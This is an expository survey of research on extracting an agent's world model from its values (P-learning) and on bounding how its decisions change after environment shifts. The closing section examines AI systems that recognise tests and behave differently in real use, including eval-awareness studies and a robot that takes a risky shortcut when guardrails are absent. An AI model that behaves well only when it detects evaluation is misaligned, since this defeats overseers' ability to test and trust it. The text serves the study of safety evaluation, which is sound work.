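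Sequential goals also depend on the history. A robot that needs more than six successes has to count them, so a reward based only on the current state and action cannot express its goal. Harwood and colleagues note a similar limit to their own theorem. It covers goals whose value depends on the policy only through the transitions it produces between states, which excludes goals that require a precise sequence of actions and states.

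Bets on the next step reveal more than goals for the next step. Such a goal rewards every action by the same rule, whereas a bet can apply to one action and leave the other with a known payoff of zero. The agent's choice then shows how an unknown probability compares with known odds, as in Nayebi's lotteries.

### From values to probabilities

Numerical values make the problem easier. If someone knew that starting a minute in the warm room is worth 1.39 more than starting it in the cold one, they could immediately tell the first box from the second. Letcher and colleagues show that the values for enough different goals determine the whole transition table.

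They count rewards on arrival, as in the maze. Let r(s′, g) be the reward for reaching state s′ when the agent is pursuing goal g, and V(s′, g) the value of continuing from there. The value of taking action a in state s is then

Q(s, a, g) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g), where M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g).

This is the Bellman equation, which agents normally use to compute values from known or sampled transitions. Here the observer knows the values, the policy and the reward, so only the transition probabilities are unknown, and the equation is linear in them. Each goal gives one equation per state and action.

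In the first box, arriving in the warm room is worth 3.61 and arriving in the cold room 2.22. Pressing red in the warm room is worth 2.64. If p is the chance that the press leads to the warm room, then

3.61p + 2.22(1 − p) = 2.64,

so p = 0.30. One goal is enough because there is only one unknown. With more possible next states there are more unknowns, and the observer needs more goals.

### P-learning

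For larger problems, Letcher and colleagues propose P-learning, an algorithm that keeps an agent's values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until it fits them. This reverses Q-learning, which adjusts the values until they fit the environment.

Let M be the matrix with one row for each goal and one column for each state, and let Q(s, a) be the column of values of one action for all the goals. Starting from a guess P₀(s, a), the algorithm repeats

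Pₙ₊₁(s, a) = Pₙ(s, a) − αMᵀ[MPₙ(s, a) − Q(s, a)].

The bracket is the difference between the values that the current model implies and the agent's actual values. The step size α must be positive and below 2/σ², where σ is the largest singular value of M, the most that M can stretch a vector of length 1. The model then converges to

M⁺Q(s, a) + (I − M⁺M)P₀(s, a),

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which equals the ordinary inverse if M has one. The first term is the part of the answer that comes from the values, and the second is what remains of the initial guess. If the rank of M equals the number of states, the second term is zero and the answer is unique.

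In the maze, the two squares three steps from the goal have identical columns in M. Every update changes their probabilities by the same amount, so any difference between them in the final model comes from the initial guess. When the rank of M is too low, the result can also include negative "probabilities". A variant of the algorithm prevents this by moving each estimate back to the nearest valid distribution.

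In continuous environments, a neural network replaces the table, and training reduces the same mismatch. The algorithm samples next states from the model it is fitting, so it needs no new data from the environment. It does need the agent's values, which usually requires access to the agent's network as well as its behaviour. If those values are wrong, the algorithm still fits the model to them as closely as it can. The result may reflect what the agent implicitly believes about the environment, but it need not be accurate.

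### How many goals are enough?

The number of goals depends mainly on how random the environment is. For environments with finitely many states, Letcher and colleagues prove that the following numbers are enough for almost every choice of rewards.

| Environment | Number of goals |
|---|---|
| Each action has one certain result | 1 |
| At most N possible results, and the observer knows which | N − 1 |
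| At most N possible results, but the observer does not know which | 2N − 1 |
| Any transition probabilities | The number of states |

In a deterministic environment, the observer only has to find the state whose arrival value matches the value of the action. This works whenever no two states have the same arrival value. In the maze, many states do, because the reward is zero everywhere except at the goal. Adding a little random noise to the reward of each square breaks all these ties with probability 1.

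For a random environment, a natural choice is one goal per state, with a reward of 1 for reaching it. For any fixed policies, this choice works at all but a finite number of discount factors. Letcher and colleagues construct a three-state environment where it fails only at γ = 1/√2.

The results also allow for errors in the values. Let m be the number of actions, and let ε be the largest error in any action's values, summed over the goals. In a deterministic environment, let Δ be the smallest difference between the arrival values of two states. The observer still recovers the dynamics exactly if ε is less than Δ/[2(1 + γm)], and no method can guarantee exact recovery if ε is at least Δ/2. In a random environment, the total error in an action's estimated probabilities is at most ε(1 + γm) times the size of M⁺. That size is large when the goals are nearly redundant, so small errors in the values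 can cause large errors in the probabilities, just as they can when rain barely affects the supply of a crop.

Observing one goal under many discount factors cannot replace observing more goals. Suppose an action leads to one of three final states, where the agent stays forever and earns 1, 2 or 3 at each step. Moving some probability from the middle state to the other two, half to each, leaves the average reward unchanged, so the action's value stays the same for every discount factor and every policy. A second discount factor could show whether the mouse liked warmth or the red lever, but it cannot distinguish the old probabilities from the new ones. A second goal that rewards only the middle state can distinguish them, because the action's value then depends on the probability of reaching that state.

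When the states are continuous, the guarantees depend more on where the goals are than on how many there are. If the dynamics are deterministic and the agent stops on arriving within a distance σ of its goal, goals that cover the state space and a margin of width σ around it are enough. With a Gaussian reward, which falls off smoothly with distance from the goal, a finite number of goals can be enough. Under strong smoothness assumptions and with one policy for all goals, almost any 2d + 1 goals are enough in d dimensions.

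For random dynamics in a continuous space, the theorems cover only agents that follow the same policy for every goal and record that policy's value for each goal. For these agents, Gaussian goals that fill any small region are enough. Letcher and colleagues expect similar results for agents that change their policy with the goal, but have not proved them.

### Extracting models from trained agents

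Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on agents trained in several simulated environments. In FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms, P-learning recovered the dynamics almost perfectly with 1 goal when moves were deterministic, 4 when wind could blow the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could also be teleported.

The theorem requires goals that cover the whole state space, which for Reacher, the simulated arm with two joints, includes the joints' speeds. The agent had only four goals, each a position for its fingertip, and its learned values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57. Even so, the extracted model's error was only 0.00012, and policies planned entirely inside that model were close to optimal for three new goals: a more distant fingertip position, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds.

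One possible explanation is that P-learning needs the values to be consistent from one step to the next, and they can be fairly consistent while being far from correct. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, small mismatches can accumulate into errors up to 100 times as large. The model's design may also have helped, since it assumes deterministic dynamics and predicts the next state as the current one plus a learned change, which suits an arm that moves only a little at each step. The success on new goals is stronger evidence than the low prediction error, because planning depends on getting those small changes right.

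In MountainCar, a car has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. The model extracted from an agent trained on four positions was again good enough to plan for new goals, such as reaching the top without exceeding a speed limit. A second agent, trained on four speeds, gave almost the same model. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the models' shared error may come from the training or extraction method, which was the same for both.

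They also trained Reacher agents with 42 different network sizes, ten times each, and compared the agents' average rewards with the errors in their extracted models. The rank correlation was −0.98, so agents with higher rewards almost always had more accurate models. However, only network size varied, and a suitable size could improve both the rewards and the model without either affecting the other. The correlation may therefore be weaker among agents that differ in other ways, such as training data or goals.

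## Can behaviour in a new environment be predicted from past behaviour?

An observer who extracted an agent's complete causal model could predict what the agent would do after any change to its environment. More often, the observer has only a record of the agent's decisions and their results in one environment. Bellot and colleagues calculated how much this record narrows down what the agent will do in a new environment.

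They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a structural causal model of its environment and always chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. The observer can see the utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and knows how often each result follows each decision, so the agent must have tried every decision some of the time. The agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision there. The environment then shifts, and the agent knows about the shift. Many different models would make the agent grounded in the old environment, and the observer does not know which one it has.

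An agent is weakly predictable after a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is not the best in any compatible model. The agent is strongly predictable if only one decision remains. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

### Two models that disagree about a second drug

In Bellot and colleagues' example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Utility Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Z is 1 if the patient's blood pressure is above a certain level. Patients come in five equally common types, and nobody can tell which type a patient is. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the outcome with A and then with B.

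| Type | Usual Z | Usual outcome | Outcome if Z is set to 1, first model | Outcome if Z is set to 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models fit everything the observer has seen, and in both the system prefers B, which cures 60% of patients. Suppose the system has to treat patients who also take a second drug that sets Z to 1. In the first model B is still better, by 80% to 20%. In the second model A is better, by 80% to 40%. The observer therefore cannot tell which treatment the system will choose.

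The record does not justify predicting B, even though B has cured every patient with Z = 1 and A only half of them. Those patients all belong to types 1 and 4. The second drug also changes the blood pressure of the other three types, and the record has no data on how they would respond. Observing Z = 1 is again different from setting it, as in the causal hierarchy theorem.

The preference gap is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another in the agent's model. With Z set to 1, types 1 and 4 respond as usual, while anything from none to all of the other 60% may recover. B therefore cures between 40% and 100% of patients, and A between 20% and 80%. Writing P_A and P_B for the probabilities observed under each treatment, we get these lower bounds on the gap:

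- B over A: P_B(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P_A(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4
- A over B: P_B(Z = 1, Y = 0) + P_A(Z = 1, Y = 1) − 1 = 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

Both are negative, so each treatment is the worse one in some compatible model, and the observer can exclude neither.

These are the no-assumption bounds on a causal effect, applied to the agent's model instead of the world. A trial of the second drug would therefore not be enough to predict the agent's choice. It might show that B is better when Z is set to 1, but A could still be better according to the agent's model, because grounding covers only the old environment.

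### When the observer can rule out a decision

If the agent sees nothing about the case before it decides, the observer can rule out a decision d\* after do(Z = z) exactly when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_d\*(Z = z, Y = 0) > 1.

In words, count the successes of d and the failures of d\*, but only in cases that already had Z = z, and express each as a share of all cases under that decision. The two shares must add up to more than 1. If the decision does not affect Z, the condition becomes

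P(Z = z) × (1 + g) > 1,

where g is the difference between the success rates of d and d\* in cases that already had Z = z. Since g is at most 1, the observer can exclude a decision only if more than half of the past cases already had the value that the shift imposes. In the medical example g is 0.5, so more than two thirds of patients would need to have Z = 1, and only 40% do.

Suppose instead that 80% of patients have Z = 1, and that B still cures all of them and A cures half. With Z set to 1 for everyone, B cures at least 80% of patients and A cures at most 60% (half of the 80% and all of the other 20%). The lower bound on the gap is 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, so the observer can rule out A. With only two treatments, the system is therefore strongly predictable. If a third treatment, C, cured 90% of patients with Z = 1, it would cure between 72% and 92% of everyone after the shift. The observer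 could still rule out A but could not choose between B and C, so the system would be only weakly predictable.

The full theorem allows the agent to see some context c, such as whether the patient has a fever. Let p be the probability of seeing both c and Z = z, let q be the probability that Z has some other value, and let m be the average utility in cases with both c and Z = z. Each can depend on the decision. The observer can rule out d\* in context c if and only if, for some other decision d,

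m_d p_d / (p_d + q_d) − (m_d\* p_d\* + q_d\*) / (p_d\* + q_d\*) > 0.

The first fraction is the lowest possible expected utility of d in that context, and the second is the highest possible for d\*. Both values occur if everyone whose Z changes ends up with context c, fails with d and succeeds with d\*. If the inequality fails for every d, Bellot and colleagues can construct a compatible model in which d\* is at least as good as the alternatives.

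Behaviour is harder to predict in rare contexts. Suppose a quarter of the patients with Z = 1 have a fever, and the treatments work as well for them as for the others. Then p and q are both 0.2, and the difference is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The observer can no longer rule out A for patients with a fever.

### Other assumptions and other data

The table shows how the lower bounds in the original medical example change with the assumptions.

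| Assumption | B over A | A over B |
|---|---|---|
| As above | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| The agent pursues a proxy for recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The agent knows that blood pressure will change, but not how | −1 | −1 |
| The agent knows that 90% of the new patients have Z = 1 | −0.56 | −0.89 |
| Blood pressure and recovery have no hidden common cause | 0.5 | −0.5 |

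If the agent's probabilities may be wrong, each of the two observed shares can fall by 0.1, or to zero if the share is less than 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated this case by random search and got −0.55 and −0.88, slightly short of the true minimum. The same tolerance would reduce the bound of 0.2 in the second case to zero, so the observer could no longer rule out A.

In the third row, the system maximises its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of recoveries at Z = 1 as successes. The bound for B over A is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1. A bound of this form can never be positive, so this assumption alone never rules out a decision. The observer must also assume a limit on how often the system counts a failure as a success. If the system counts at most 10% of failures at Z = 1 as successes, then in the second case B scores at least 0.72 and A at most 0.64, so the observer can again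 rule out A. With no assumption about how the measure relates to recovery, the observer faces the ambiguity of rewards again, and both bounds are −1.

The record is equally useless if the agent knows only that something about blood pressure will change. The agent's model may imply that every patient will switch to the other level, and nobody has seen any patient at both levels.

Knowing how common Z = 1 is among the new patients helps a little. The fifth row covers patients who have Z = 1 after the shift. Only 10% of patients have Z = 0 after the shift, so at least three quarters of those who used to have Z = 1 still do, and these patients respond as before. Bellot and colleagues' general formula for this case is not always tight, and it gives only −1 for A over B.

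Causal structure helps most. If nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery, setting Z to 1 has the same results as observing it, and the gap is exactly 1 − 0.5. But the agent's model has to share this structure, because a fact about the world doesn't help to predict the agent if it is missing from the model.

Records from more environments can only narrow the range, provided the agent is grounded in each of them. Suppose a new hospital will set every patient's blood pressure and also put everyone on a diet. If 40% of past patients had both that blood pressure and that diet, with cure rates of 100% under B and 50% under A, the bound for B over A is again −0.4. If the observer has also seen the system in a hospital where everyone was on the diet, 80% had Z = 1 and the cure rates were the same, the bound rises to 0.2, which excludes A.

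### Harm and fairness

A treatment with the higher cure rate may still harm some patients, and an observer may want to know whether the system's own model implies this. On one common definition, B harms a patient relative to A if the patient would recover with A but not with B. As with other counterfactuals, the cure rates do not determine how many patients B harms. In the usual environment, A cures 40% and B cures 60%. Everyone whom A would cure may also recover with B, in which case B harms nobody. Or the 40% whom B fails may be exactly the people whom A would cure. In general, if a and b are the cure rates of A and B, the share harmed by B lies between

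max(0, a − b) and min(a, 1 − b).

The paper gives a different formula, from max(0, a + b − 1) to min(a, b), which bounds the share of patients who would recover whichever treatment they received. It happens to give the same range here, 0 to 0.4. But if the system gave A when it could have given B, the correct range would be 0.2 to 0.6, so the system's model would have to imply that it was harming at least a fifth of its patients, while the paper's formula would wrongly allow zero.

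Other records can narrow the range. If the observer knows the treatments do not affect blood pressure, B can harm at most 20% of patients, because B cures everyone with Z = 1.

Fairness is harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if, in the agent's model, the expected utility would be the same had that person belonged to another group, such as the other sex. Suppose the average utility in one group is 0.7. Had the same people belonged to the other group, it could have been anything from 0 to 1, so the difference lies between −0.7 and 0.3. This range always has width 1 and includes zero, so behaviour cannot show that an agent's decisions are unfair in its model, or that they are nearly fair.

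Another definition uses the difference between the average utility if everyone belonged to one group and the average if everyone belonged to the other, with the remaining recorded variables held fixed. The data constrain this difference, but the range of possible values also always includes zero.

### If the agent is not optimal or has no consistent model

Suppose the system in the second case overlooks small differences in utility, and reliably rejects a treatment only if another is better by more than λ. The observer can then exclude A only if λ is below 0.2. A system that sometimes chooses at random could give A regardless of what its model implied. Some developers train systems never to take certain actions, however high their expected utility, and such a rule could make a system refuse B.

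A more basic problem arises if no single model guides the agent. For example, a system might copy whatever worked for the most similar past patient. In the old environment it would choose B, just like a grounded system that maximises utility. After the shift, it might match patients on some irrelevant feature. No lower bound on the preference gap would then rule anything out, and the observer could not detect this from the record of the old environment. The observer could also ask the system what it would do, but Bellot and colleagues do not use this evidence because the answer may not match what the system later does.

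One could also object that the bounds are too cautious because they allow for every compatible model, however contrived. In the second model, raising blood pressure makes A work for two types of patient it didn't work for before, and makes B stop working for one of those types. A pharmacologist might find that unlikely, and an observer who gave each model a probability could then predict B with some confidence. That seems a sensible way to make everyday predictions. But the probabilities would have to come from outside the record and describe what this system is likely to have learned, which may differ from what a pharmacologist would expect.

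### From tests to deployment

Developers test AI systems before release and hope the systems will behave the same way in use. If a system can tell a test from real use, the two are different environments. Let Z be 1 when the system judges a case to be real use. If it recognises every test, the observer has no cases with Z = 1, so the lower bound on every preference gap is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the tests do not rule out any value of the gap.

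If a system doesn't always recognise tests, they still provide some information about how it behaves in real use. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of tests. If it mistakes half of the tests for real use, and those tests otherwise resemble real use, it will misbehave in at most 2% of real cases. If it mistakes only one test in a hundred for real use, all the misbehaviour could be in those tests, and the rate in real use could be as high as 100%.

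*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem as a theorem about identifiability. The theorem assumes that tests cover finitely many situations, that a system's behaviour can depend on cues about whether it is being tested, and that two possible systems behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test can distinguish the two systems. The last assumption is almost the same as the conclusion, so the important question is how easily real systems could satisfy it.

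In a simplified version of Santos-Grueiro's example, a robot must cross a grid that contains lava. Every test layout has guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use have them. One robot always avoids the lava. A second needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees no guardrails. All three pass every test. The second robot's test results are as misleading as the third's, even though it has no hidden aim and does not detect that it is being tested.

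Santos-Grueiro also limits how much behaviour can change. Let V be the largest difference, for any set of actions, between its probability in tests and in real use. Let I be the information, in nats (units of about 1.44 bits), that the system's observations give about which setting it is in, when both are equally likely. Then

V ≤ √(2I).

If the guardrails are the only difference between the settings, I is 0.216 and V is at most 0.66. A direct count gives a tighter limit of 0.5, because guardrails are 50 percentage points less common in real use and behaviour that depends on them can differ by at most that much. The third robot reaches this limit. Removing the cues that distinguish tests from real use therefore limits how much behaviour can differ between them.

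If the cue for bad behaviour appears in a small share ε of test cases, the chance that m independent tests all miss it is (1 − ε)ᵐ. For ε = 0.001, a thousand tests all miss it 37% of the time, and five thousand less than 1%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that any estimate of deployment risk has a worst-case error at least proportional to this chance. More tests help here because the difficulty is a finite sample, but they do not help if the cue never appears in tests.

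A system can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), it may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), published by OpenAI, compared six models in the two settings on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations.

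Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them the test's purpose changed their success rates substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. This suggests that the models' beliefs about the purpose mattered more than knowing that they were being tested. The comparison with real use is weaker evidence than this experiment, because it depends on how similar the situations were.

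Developers can also make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real traffic. In simulated deployments, the rates on three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The simulations are therefore better evidence about real use, although a system could still respond to a cue that none of the three measures detects.
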